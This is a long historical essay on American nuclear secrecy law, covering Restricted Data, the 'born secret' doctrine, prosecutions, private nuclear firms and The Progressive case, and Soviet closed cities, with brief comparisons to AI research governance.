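The Espionage Act had at least two gaps. Prosecutors had to show that the information concerned national defense, which could be hard if it came from research on nuclear power. In November 1945 a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, because he had compiled the reports from public sources. The Act also allowed the death penalty only for spying in wartime, and the maximum in peacetime was 20 years in prison.

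War Department lawyers drafted the first atomic energy bill, which reached Congress in October 1945. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge led the opposition because they thought the bill gave the military too much control and its security rules were too strict. On December 20 Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that would have left basic science free.

McMahon's bill separated "basic scientific information", which anyone could share, from "related technical information", which the government would restrict. Basic information included theory and achievable results, but not the techniques for achieving them. One witness told the Senate committee that in his experience the two ran into one another "in indescribable confusion".

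Fermi's 1940 measurement of carbon shows that the witness was right. McMahon's first bill would probably have let physicists publish the measurement because it was a plain result in nuclear physics, yet it was perhaps the most useful fact that American physicists withheld from Germany.

Peaceful and military uses were just as hard to separate. Senator Edwin Johnson, who sat on the committee, said in January 1946 that almost all the scientists who had appeared before it had made this point. He understood them to say that a country that made plutonium while producing power was 75 percent of the way to a weapon. Congress concluded that it had to control weapons, power and the underlying science together.

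According to Wellerstein's timeline, *Liminal 1946* (2013), the committee added the new "draconian" secrecy provision in April. The House then added FBI investigations and the possibility of death or life imprisonment to the bill. President Truman signed it on August 1.

### "All data"

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the category of Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on three subjects, except whatever the AEC decided it could safely publish. The 1954 Act kept this structure but changed some of the wording.

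| | 1946 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization" | "design, manufacture, or utilization" |
| Materials | production of "fissionable material" | production of "special nuclear material" |
| Energy | use of that material to produce "power" | use of that material to produce "energy" |
| Test for release | publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security | publication would not create "undue risk" to them |

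The 1954 Act added the word "design", which the 1946 text had oddly left out. The term "special nuclear material" was meant to cover fusion fuel such as tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The most important change was to the test for releasing information. Under the 1946 test, a strict official could withhold nearly everything, because almost any fact about a reactor might help an enemy a little. The 1954 test let officials accept a small risk in return for a benefit. Congress wanted them to do so because American companies needed reactor data to build power plants.

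Neither definition mentions who produced the data or whether an official has examined it. Over the years the government came to read "all data" literally. Under this reading, known as the "born secret" doctrine, information on these subjects is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.

Taken literally, the doctrine means that a physicist without a clearance who, working at home, found a new way to make plutonium would have no right to keep the notes. Telling an unauthorized person about the idea could be a crime, though thinking of it would not be. Officials have softened the doctrine for new methods of separating isotopes, the different forms of an element. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* jokingly describes such information as classified only in "adolescence", because research on most of these methods can stay open until it shows a reasonable potential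 for separating useful quantities of nuclear material.

The doctrine made little practical difference in 1946, because the government owned the plants and nearly all the material, and its own program produced almost all new atomic information. The difficult cases came later, when private companies and magazines produced such information themselves.

The definition also limited officials, who could remove a fact from the category but could not add a new subject to it. For decades they believed they could not restrict a fact again after releasing it. From 1955 to 1978 they released a great deal of information, partly to promote nuclear power at home and abroad. Some of it proved more useful for making weapons than they had expected, and this became a greater concern after India's nuclear test in 1974. In 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy control some of this information again, although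 it remained officially unclassified.

### How ordinary classification differs

The president sets the rules for most American secrets by executive order, and information becomes classified under those rules only when an authorized official decides that it should be. The current order covers only information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it. If a company invents a new radar with its own money, the design is not classified unless the government acquires some control over it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, a company's new bomb design would be Restricted Data even if the government had never heard of the company.

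The two systems overlap in a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. It covers mainly information about the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where they are and how many there are. Soldiers can see it with an ordinary military clearance. Congress created the category in 1954 because the armed forces could hardly plan to use weapons that their officers were not cleared to know about.

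A president can rewrite an executive order but not a statute. After FBI agents found classified papers at Donald Trump's Florida home in 2022, his lawyers suggested that he had declassified them while president. In *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, Wellerstein (2022) thought a president probably could not do this with nuclear secrets.

The following year prosecutors charged Trump over 31 documents, one of which concerned nuclear weapons and was marked Formerly Restricted Data. Security experts told The Japan Times (2023) that this document was unique among the 31 because only a process involving the Departments of Energy and Defense could declassify it. Under the Act, the president decides if the two departments disagree. That suggests Congress did not expect the president to act alone, but no court ruled on whether the president could, because a judge dismissed the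 case in 2024 on other grounds.

### The penalties

The Atomic Energy Act's current penalties depend mostly on what the offender intended. They are in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*.

| Section | Offense | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Passing on Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
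| 2274(b) | Passing on Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe someone will use it for either purpose | 10 years and a $50,000 fine |
| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Same intent as 2274(a) | Life in prison |
| 2276 | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying certain items containing Restricted Data | Anyone | Same intent as 2274(a) | Life in prison |
| 2277 | Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorized person | Current and former government employees, soldiers, contractors, licensees and their employees | Knowledge, or reason to know, that it is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorized | $12,500 fine |

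Suppose an engineer at a weapons plant explains a secret component to a friend who is writing a novel. The engineer knows the friend has no clearance, but neither of them is thinking about a foreign country. Under section 2277, the engineer faces a fine but no prison time. If the engineer has reason to believe the friend will sell the explanation to a foreign embassy, the maximum under section 2274(b) is ten years in prison. The maximum is life if the engineer wants the embassy to have it.

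Section 2277 does not apply to outsiders like the friend who simply repeat what they hear, though it can apply to anyone who conspires with an insider to obtain Restricted Data. Sections 2274 to 2276 apply to everyone, including people who obtained the information lawfully.

The fine for insiders is surprisingly small, but they face other risks. Under the U.S. Code, the Act does not displace other criminal laws, so prosecutors could charge the engineer under the Espionage Act, which allows up to ten years in prison for giving national defense information to someone not entitled to it. The engineer would probably also lose the clearance and the job.

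If someone is about to violate the Act, Section 2280 lets the attorney general ask a court for an order forbidding it, called an injunction. Anyone who disobeys the injunction can go to jail for contempt of court. Injunctions matter most against publishers, because imprisoning someone after publication does not make the design secret again.

In 1999 Congress raised the maximum fine under section 2274(b) from $10,000 to $500,000, five times the new maximum for the more serious offense in section 2274(a). The extra zero was probably a mistake, and the following year Congress cut the figure to $50,000 and backdated the correction.

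### The death penalty

The 1946 Act allowed death or life imprisonment for passing on, acquiring or tampering with Restricted Data, but only if the jury recommended it and the defendant had intended to injure the United States. For someone who meant only to help another country, the maximum was 20 years. The distinction could have mattered a great deal for spies like Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who could have argued that they wanted to help the Soviet Union, not hurt the United States.

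Congress abolished the death penalty under the Act for offenses committed on or after December 24, 1969. *United States v. Jackson*, decided the year before, may explain the timing. In that case the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty in the federal kidnapping law, which, like the Atomic Energy Act, allowed only a jury to impose it. The Court reasoned that this pressured defendants to give up their right to a jury trial.

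Nobody was executed under the Atomic Energy Act. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, the only Americans executed for atomic spying, were tried under the Espionage Act. Julius had recruited Ethel's brother, David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, who handed over his sketches in 1945. The Atomic Energy Act did not exist yet, and the Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after the offense. The Espionage Act allowed a death sentence because the country was at war in 1945, and the judge imposed it in April 1951.

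In June 1953, lawyers argued that the Atomic Energy Act's rules on the death penalty should apply to the Rosenbergs, because the indictment accused them of a conspiracy that had lasted until 1950, well after the Act took effect. Those rules allowed a death sentence only if the jury recommended it and the defendant intended to injure the United States. The Rosenbergs' jury had not recommended death, and the indictment accused them only of intending to help the Soviet Union. Justice William O. Douglas thought the argument serious enough to postpone the executions. Two days later the full Supreme Court overruled him, and the Rosenbergs were executed that evening. The Court ruled this way largely because the atomic spying had taken place before 1946 and the new Act had left the Espionage Act in force.

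The argument about intent deserved more than two days. But it would have been odd to let the Rosenbergs benefit from a law Congress had passed to punish atomic spying more harshly.

### Prosecutions under the Act

Prosecutors have rarely used the Act's secrecy provisions, and their best-known attempt failed. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, had copied programs for simulating nuclear explosions to an unsecured network and portable tapes. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, 39 of them for acquiring or tampering with Restricted Data. Those 39 counts carried a possible life sentence, but they required prosecutors to prove that Lee meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

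They had little evidence of that. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count under the Espionage Act, for keeping national defense information without authorization, and the government dropped the other 58. The judge sentenced him to the 278 days he had already spent in jail, most of them in solitary confinement, and apologized to him for the way the government had held him. Lee had seriously broken the security rules, but the harshest provisions of the Atomic Energy Act were wrong for his case because nobody could prove his purpose.

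Restricted Data can be an object as well as a document, because a piece of metal can reveal how it was made. Roy Oakley worked for a contractor at the former gaseous diffusion plant in Oak Ridge while it was being dismantled. He took pieces of the barriers that had separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium and tried to sell them to France, but the buyer he met in January 2007 was an FBI agent. He pleaded guilty to disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would injure the United States or help another country, and in 2009 he received six years in prison.

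Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1988, offered to help Venezuela build nuclear weapons. His wife, Marjorie Roxby Mascheroni, still worked at the laboratory as a technical writer. He was dealing with an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. A grand jury indicted the couple in 2010 on 22 counts, and both pleaded guilty in 2013 to charges that included offenses under the Atomic Energy Act. He was sentenced to five years in prison and she to a year and a day.

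The longest sentences went to Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer who worked on submarine reactors, and Diana Toebbe, a schoolteacher. He offered reactor designs to a foreign government, which passed his letter to the FBI. Agents posing as that government's representatives paid him about $100,000 in cryptocurrency and collected memory cards he had hidden for them, one inside a peanut butter sandwich. She kept watch at some of these drops.

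Both Toebbes pleaded guilty to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data. A federal judge rejected their first plea agreements as too lenient, and in November 2022 sentenced Jonathan to a little over 19 years and Diana to almost 22. Her sentence was longer partly because she had tried to send him letters from jail urging him to take all the blame. She had never worked for the Navy or held a clearance, but section 2274 applies to anyone.

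### Whether the penalties deterred anyone

Prosecutions may be rare because the penalties deter people from betraying nuclear secrets. They may also be rare because few people want to betray those secrets, because investigators miss those who do, or because the government prefers to deal with them in other ways. Court cases cannot show which explanation is right, because they involve only people whom the penalties failed to deter.

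There is some evidence for each of the other explanations. The government knew from decoded Soviet cables that Hall had been a spy, but it could not use them in court without revealing that it had broken the code. A trial can also force prosecutors to disclose more about a secret than the spy did. For less serious breaches, officials can take away a clearance, which requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. When they do prosecute, the Espionage Act is often easier to use. For example, prosecutors used it to charge Trump over the nuclear document.

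The Oakley, Mascheroni and Toebbe cases are also a poor sample because the supposed foreign buyer in all three was the FBI. Section 2274 suits undercover operations because it covers attempts, as well as disclosures to "any individual or person", so the secret does not have to reach a foreign country. But these operations catch people who are looking for a buyer. Fuchs already had a Soviet contact when he came to the United States, so an FBI agent posing as a buyer would have been unlikely to attract him.

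Still, these cases show that some people will risk a life sentence for fairly modest rewards. Oakley hoped for about $200,000. Such people probably don't think much about the difference between ten years and life, because they expect not to be caught. A higher chance of being caught would probably deter them more than a longer sentence, though it would not have stopped someone as committed as Fuchs.

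Before the Atomic Energy Act existed, the Manhattan Project kept most of its workers quiet, mainly with reprimands and warnings. Its internal history, which FAS quotes, attributes their silence to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. It also gives the more practical reason that less publicity would make it harder for the enemy to learn about the project and make the bomb more of a surprise.

That history's emphasis on loyalty is fairly persuasive, because the men who wrote it had good reason to credit their own enforcement instead. But loyalty explains why ordinary workers kept quiet better than it explains the spies. Fuchs and Hall were loyal to a cause too, and neither patriotism nor the law kept them from helping the Soviet Union. Wartime loyalty is also hard to reproduce in peacetime, when workers have no soldiers to protect and may not agree on who the enemy is.

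The penalties also applied to people the state did not employ. Diana Toebbe faced the same maximum sentence as her husband, and a contractor's laborer went to prison under the same law that applied to AEC scientists. The Act sets no limit on how many people it covers, but in practice its criminal provisions work best when leaks are rare. Prosecuting even a tenth of the wartime project's 1,500 leak cases would have meant 150 trials about a bomb the government was keeping secret.

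## Nuclear secrets produced outside the government: private firms and The Progressive

From the 1950s on, some American companies did nuclear research with their own money, and the law made some of their results secret as soon as the companies produced them. This is the closest nuclear precedent for the research AI companies now fund themselves. The nuclear companies usually complied when officials told them to stop work or keep quiet. In 1979 The Progressive, a small magazine in Wisconsin, refused to keep quiet, and the government eventually dropped its case.

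### Access permits

Before 1954, a company could generally see Restricted Data only if it was doing defense work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private industry but did not expressly provide for showing companies the secret data they would need. The AEC filled this gap on April 20, 1955, by using its administrative powers to set up the Access Permit Program, which let a company use Restricted Data on civilian atomic energy in its own business, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*.

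The company's staff still needed clearances. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) created a limited one, the L clearance, for information marked Confidential, and kept the Q clearance for anything more sensitive. Permit holders could attend seminars and visit AEC sites. In a report covering early 1956, the AEC noted that requests for access were increasing.

Permits gave companies a reason to accept secrecy rules, because the companies got valuable data in return. The AEC also learned from the permits which companies were interested in which secrets.

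### Centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins a gas containing uranium, so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall and the lighter ones, which contain uranium-235, stay closer to the center. The United States tested centrifuges during the Second World War and found them unsuitable. In the late 1950s an Austrian scientist, Gernot Zippe, designed a much lighter machine that spun like a top. His 1960 report was the last unclassified publication on the technology in the United States, according to *Supplying enriched uranium*, a 1973 article by Abajian and Fishman.

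The AEC had reason to worry that centrifuges might let someone use a stolen bomb design without building an enormous factory. Its gaseous diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky, covered 74 acres and used about 2,550 megawatts of electricity at full capacity. A centrifuge plant with the same output would need only 10 to 15 percent as much power, and a builder could start small and add machines later.

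In 1960 the United States reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep centrifuge technology secret. The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Vault* notes that A. Q. Khan, who later ran Pakistan's enrichment program, stole the technology anyway, and that it then spread to Iran and North Korea.

Four American companies were also doing private research on centrifuges. The AEC knew because it had given them access permits for the work. In the mid-to-late 1960s it asked them to stop, and all four did.

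The AEC didn't need to take anyone to court. The permits probably helped, because a company that had studied the government's secret data would have had trouble proving that it got its own results without using that data. A company could still work on centrifuges for the AEC, which paid Union Carbide and the Garrett Corporation to develop them.

A few years later the AEC changed its mind and began encouraging other companies to do the kind of work the four had given up. It expected demand for reactor fuel to outgrow its three enrichment plants and wanted private industry to build the next ones. In June 1971 it announced that it would let companies see its enrichment technology. Seven companies, including General Electric, Westinghouse and Exxon Nuclear, got access to secret data on both diffusion and centrifuges, and permission to do their own research.

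By August 1973 no company had agreed to build a plant. A diffusion plant would cost about a billion dollars, and any private plant would need a construction permit and operating license from the AEC, which would also check how the company planned to protect classified information. Abajian and Fishman, executives of Electro-Nucleonics, complained that the AEC still kept detailed cost figures secret, which made it hard for companies to plan or approach investors. Electro-Nucleonics was one of the seven companies, so they would have benefited from more openness. But their complaint was reasonable, since few investors would put a billion dollars into a plant without knowing what it would cost to run.

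The AEC also wanted to know when new ways of separating isotopes became promising enough to classify. According to Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, the agency published a notice in 1972 telling "any person" working on such a method to report it once it worked, so the agency could give guidance on classification. The notice applied to people without a permit or contract, but the AEC depended on them to come forward.

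### KMS Industries and laser fusion

Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, did come forward. In 1968 the AEC sent him to a conference in the Soviet Union on new ways to produce fusion, including with lasers. Other researchers were trying to heat the fuel with a laser, but Brueckner and a colleague found by simulation that a laser could compress it. When the laser shone on a small ball of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, the light boiled away the ball's surface, and the resulting pressure crushed the rest of the fuel inward.

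This was close to a weapons secret. In a hydrogen bomb, X-rays from an atomic explosion compress the fusion fuel, and Brueckner had known this since he consulted for Los Alamos in 1953. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), he said that he had not set out to find compression but that his knowledge of the bomb had in some way influenced his early designs. A Los Alamos scientist had accused him of stealing the idea.

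The boundary between open and secret research was narrow. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's *WNP-28 Classification Bulletin* (1969), researchers could openly discuss confining hot fuel with magnetic fields or heating an isolated lump of it with a focused beam, but using the inertia of surrounding matter to compress the fuel was secret.

The government had paid for the first calculations. Brueckner remembered an AEC grant, but Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), based on a talk by Wellerstein, reports that the AEC showed no interest and the Department of Defense paid instead. The next stage was privately funded. Brueckner was already a consultant to KMS Industries, a company run by Keeve "Kip" Siegel, a former physics professor. Siegel agreed to fund a laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, called KMS Fusion, and an oil company later invested in it.

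Brueckner told the AEC about his results himself, and its director of classification suggested that he apply for patents. But in October 1969, officials ordered him and Siegel to stop work at once. The AEC claimed that the work was legally Restricted Data, and officials threatened Brueckner with jail for possessing nuclear weapons technology. Siegel appealed to the press, leaking details of the invention and complaining that the government was silencing his company.

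Brueckner and Siegel also met with the AEC's commissioners, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, decided to let the work go ahead under secrecy rules. Papers in Brueckner's files suggest that everyone on the project had to be an American citizen and that nobody who had worked on earlier military laser projects could take part. Brueckner did not remember these conditions. He recalled the AEC as strict but fair and thought it had delayed him by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a less friendly impression. The letters are probably better evidence of how the two sides got along, since Brueckner was looking back almost 40 years.

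KMS Fusion hired about 40 scientists and built a large laser, but it was competing with the agency that controlled what it could publish. John Nuckolls, at the government's Livermore weapons laboratory in California, had been working on laser fusion since 1960. In May 1972 the government first let Nuckolls speak about it in public, and in September he and his colleagues published the basic method in *Nature*. KMS lost much of its lead, because other companies and countries could now start on the same idea. Brueckner was upset that Nuckolls could publish things Brueckner had not been allowed to say.

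Scienceline presents the release as a response to Siegel's leaks. Whatever the motive, the government could decide when a private company's advantage ended, and it did not have to make its own laboratory wait to compensate the company.

In May 1974 KMS announced in a press release that its laser had compressed pellets and produced what it believed were neutrons from fusion (*KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion*, Physics Today, 1974). But Brueckner's team had calculated that about a kilojoule of laser energy would ignite the fuel, and the energy actually needed was about a thousand times higher. Brueckner returned to his university that year. In 1975 Siegel had a fatal stroke while asking a congressional committee for support.

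KMS then signed contracts in 1976 and 1977 to run lasers and make fuel pellets for the federal program, and auditors found that it had met all the requirements, according to GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc., in the Department of Energy's Laser* (1978). Secrecy had hurt the company commercially, but it didn't cause the technical failure, because a private fusion reactor would not have worked with the lasers of the 1970s even if the AEC had not interfered.

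### SILEX

In 1992 an Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing SILEX, a way to enrich uranium with lasers. In 1996 USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. President Clinton wrote to Congress in 1999 about nuclear cooperation with Australia involving SILEX, so American officials knew about the process well before they classified it.

By then the Department of Energy had tightened its own procedure. Public interest groups had objected to letting the government classify information it had neither produced nor paid for. Under a 1998 rule, only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary could classify such information, personally and in writing, and the department had to tell the public each time.

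It first used this procedure for SILEX. On June 26, it announced in the Federal Register (2001) that the secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process as Restricted Data, without specifying which ones. Officials said the method could help make uranium for weapons as well as for power plants. The owners did not contest the decision, which an official called "non-adversarial", according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001).

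The department's classification director recalled at least one case similar to SILEX, involving another laser method for separating isotopes, and a former director recalled KMS. Some accounts still treat SILEX as the only case of its kind, as Secrecy News did before correcting the claim. The official notice of SILEX's classification is from 2001, but Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation* repeats a Greenpeace report that the department classified it in 1996.

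General Electric still licensed the technology after it was classified, and agreed to pay Silex Systems royalties of up to 12 percent. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's licensing work, approved a General Electric-Hitachi plant using SILEX in North Carolina. Arms control groups, including FAS, opposed it because they thought the technology could help weapons spread. The NRC's *Summary Of Meeting With DOS And DOE On Control Of Restricted Data* (2018) records that officials were still meeting in April 2018 about how to control Restricted Data at the company developing the technology.

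The owners had little reason to fight secrecy, because they wanted to sell enrichment rather than publish papers about it, and secrecy kept the details from competitors. American law would have been harder to enforce against an Australian company working only in Australia, but Silex Systems needed an American partner, and any plant in the United States needed a federal license.

### How Morland found the hydrogen bomb secret

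The government had censored a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb once before. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos. The magazine complied without a court order. It removed several sentences, and the printing plates of the deleted passages and 3,000 finished copies were destroyed.

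*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, sold about 40,000 copies. In 1978 its editors commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had little training in physics and no security clearance. He interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had worked out the key idea behind the hydrogen bomb with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1951. Morland used these sources to draw what he thought the inside of a hydrogen bomb looked like. According to Wilson, the drawings were accurate enough to alarm the government.

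Morland turned a vague question into a series of more precise ones. He could use a hint in one source to decide what to ask the next scientist, then check whether the answers fit together, so no single source had to give away the whole design. Compartmentalization is meant to stop people inside a secret program from piecing together the design this way, but Morland could combine fragments that had already left the program.

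On February 27, 1979, the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials concluded that much of the article was Restricted Data. They met with the editors on March 2 and offered to help rewrite those parts. On March 7, the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish the article unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8, and the next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

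### The argument in court

The government asked for a prior restraint, a court order that blocks publication in advance instead of punishing it afterward. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

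The defendants argued that Morland had used information that was already public, that other countries had it or could get it, and that the government was only guessing about the harm. Erwin Knoll, the editor, wanted the article to show that secrecy did not protect the country. The government replied that part of the article had never been published before. It also claimed that public facts could become secret when someone combined them, if the combination would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

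The government's argument about combined facts was partly right. A correct description of a weapon can be much more useful than the scattered facts behind it, because a reader no longer has to work out which facts matter. But the argument also makes the law very hard to follow, because a writer who uses only public sources cannot know in advance which combination is forbidden when the government's list of secrets is secret.

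In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the judge sided with the government on March 26. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources. Bethe, whose own work the AEC had once censored, had stated for the government that the design was not in the public literature. The judge did not think the article was a guide for amateurs, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and build one sooner.

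Warren cited the French physicists of the late 1930s to show how much one idea could matter. Their equations did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions over many steps, and nobody noticed for about a year. He also observed that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test.

Warren said the Pentagon Papers case was different because those papers were history and the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment. This time the government could also rely on a specific law, the Atomic Energy Act. The Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that a government could prevent the publication of troop movements in wartime, and Warren compared publishing the design to that.

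His main reason was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage freedom of the press, but that mistake could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This reasoning is weaker than it looks because Warren compared the sizes of the two harms but not their likelihoods. The expected harm from publishing is the size of the harm multiplied by how much publication raises its probability. If the harm is the death of everyone, even a tiny increase in probability can outweigh the loss of free speech, and the same argument would justify banning almost any technical article about nuclear weapons. Warren would have done better to ask how much time Morland's article would save a country that could already afford reactors, enrichment plants and a staff of physicists. Such a country could have read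 the same encyclopedias Morland did. Warren was right that saving time could matter, but he had only competing expert opinions about how much time the article would save.

Warren was reluctant to rule. FAS had urged both sides to settle, warning that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered the two sides a panel of two weapons scientists, two journalists and a lawyer or retired judge to review the disputed passages. They did not reach an agreement, and he issued a preliminary injunction that afternoon. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

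The secrecy rules made the case hard to defend. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could write. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended closed hearings, but could not tell their clients what they heard. Warren heard the defense's request to lift the injunction at another closed hearing on June 12, according to his *Memorandum and Order*, and left the injunction in place.

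### How the case ended

The injunction applied to the magazine, its editors and Morland, but other people were also trying to work out the secret. One was Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons. He described the bomb's design in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper in the magazine's city, printed the letter on September 16, 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

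The lawsuit had probably made the secret easier to find. Officials usually refuse to comment on guesses about weapons, so outsiders cannot tell a good guess from a bad one. By going to court over Morland's article, the government revealed that he was at least partly right and gave other people a reason to look for the secret themselves.

Because the case ended early, no higher court decided whether the government can stop someone without a clearance from publishing Restricted Data worked out from public sources. Warren's ruling was only preliminary, and other judges do not have to follow it. He believed he could have issued the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act, because the danger was so serious. A higher court might have rejected that view, or limited the "born secret" doctrine to information that originated with the government.

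There was also a dispute over whether the Act covered publication. It forbids people to "communicate, transmit or disclose" Restricted Data, and Warren held that this includes printing it in a magazine. James Goodale, a press lawyer writing in the New York Law Journal, pointed out that national security laws typically distinguish communicating from publishing, and that the government had lost a similar argument over the Pentagon Papers. If Goodale was right, a court could have ruled for the magazine without deciding the constitutional question.

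### Why the companies were easier to control

The companies needed approvals that only the government could give. The centrifuge companies needed permits to see secret data, KMS needed permission to continue, and SILEX needed a licensed plant before it could earn anything in the United States. Each also had investors or partners who would not want to pay for work that might lead to prosecution. The AEC could therefore stop a project by making its future uncertain, without proving in court that it had the right to stop it.

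Morland needed only a typewriter and people willing to talk to him. He had no clearance for the government to withdraw and no plant for it to license. The government could threaten him with prison, but *The Progressive* wanted a public fight over secrecy, so being sued helped its cause. *Scientific American* was just as independent of the AEC in 1950 but gave way, which suggests that a publisher's attitude matters as much as its legal position.

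The kind of secret mattered too. SILEX was a new process, and its owners could keep the important details to themselves. The basic idea of the hydrogen bomb was almost 30 years old, and many people had dropped hints about it, so stopping one writer did not prevent others from combining those hints.

The government could exercise this control without being the employer, but it needed the organizations to be few, identifiable and dependent on its approval. Like KMS, an AI company has investors and a business to lose, but it doesn't need secret government data or nuclear material for its research. If its staff publish a method, or a competitor discovers the same one, officials face the problem they had with Morland and Hansen.

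## Closed nuclear cities in the Soviet Union and Russia

The Soviet government controlled the press, so it never had to sue a magazine to keep a nuclear secret out of print. It also employed the scientists and owned the laboratories. From 1946 it built closed cities, which people could enter or live in only with official permission, so it could control nuclear workers at home as well as at work. *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) describes ten of these cities as the core of the Soviet weapons program. Scientists at Sarov designed the bombs, and a plant at Ozersk made the plutonium.

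### Towns that were not on the map

In April 1946 the government set up its first nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov, the site of a former monastery about 250 miles from Moscow. Security troops began fencing the area in the summer of 1947, and that year officials erased the name Sarov from all maps and documents. By 1948 the town was completely cut off. Its code name, Arzamas-16, combined the name of a city about 47 miles away with a postal number. Ozersk, in the southern Urals, was code-named Chelyabinsk-40 and later Chelyabinsk-65. Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that closed cities borrowed their isolation and their misleading language from the Gulag, the Soviet system of prison camps.

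The need for concealment even determined where Ozersk was built. Planners first proposed a site near the Ufa River, where the plutonium plant would have needed cooling towers. In a November 1945 letter, Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, warned that steam from the towers would reveal the plant, especially in winter. He urged a move to Lake Kyzyltash, which held enough water to cool the reactors without towers. The main objection was that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov pointed out that the area was full of lakes with similar shapes. Bukharin quotes the letter at length in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*.

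Sarov's outer fences enclosed about 90 square miles of town and forest. Inside them, the laboratories and test areas had their own double or triple fences. A decree that Stalin signed in 1947 assigned 1,400 guards to the site. A wider zone surrounded the city, and every resident of that zone needed a permit. Nonresidents could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms there.

Officials also had to hide the residents from the census. *Paradoxes of Counting the Population of Closed Cities in the USSR* (Raisikh, 2024) reports that they counted more than a million people from closed towns of all kinds as residents of other places. The 1989 figure for Irkutsk, for example, included about 49,000 people who lived elsewhere. Statisticians never fully corrected the old censuses, so when these people were no longer included in the counts for some cities in the 1990s, researchers mistook the change for a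 real decline in population.

### Prisoners and soldiers

Prisoners did much of the construction. In late 1947 more than 20,000 were working at Ozersk and about 10,000 at Sarov. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes a secret set of camps created for the atomic project under Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, who also ran the project.

The secret police, later called the KGB, had a policy against sending prisoners with less than three years left to serve to the construction sites, because a freed prisoner would normally go home and could describe what he had built. When the construction ended, the prisoners finished their terms in the remote Vorkuta camps. After their release they had to live in the far north or Central Asia, and none could return to central Russia until 1955, when some were allowed to. Soldiers who had worked on the sites signed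 a 25-year nondisclosure agreement when they left the army, and the secret police had orders to hire them for other secret projects.

Like the Soviet program, the Manhattan Project risked leaks from departing construction workers, but it relied on telling them very little. The Soviet government could also decide where its builders went next.

### Life behind the fence

The people who ran the plants and laboratories were recommended by existing staff and then underwent a background investigation. On arrival they signed an agreement not to reveal anything that might help an outsider find the city, including the names of nearby rivers and lakes. They could not make personal phone calls outside the city, and censors read all their mail. Officials also encouraged them to limit correspondence and visits with people elsewhere.

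At first residents could leave only on business, with rare exceptions for medical treatment and family emergencies. The security director had to approve each trip, and officers checked how long it lasted. By 1954 plant directors could let selected workers go away on vacation, though anyone who stayed in the city instead got a bonus of half a month's pay. The strictest isolation ended after about ten years, in 1957, when all residents received passes that let them leave for a day whenever they wanted.

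The bomb scientist Yuli Khariton recalled that at Sarov "Beria's people were everywhere." The police also depended on informers. According to Bukharin, the KGB had about 166,000 agents nationwide in the late 1960s, almost three for each of its officers. That total doesn't show how many lived in closed cities, but the KGB had special units for the nuclear sites and their surroundings.

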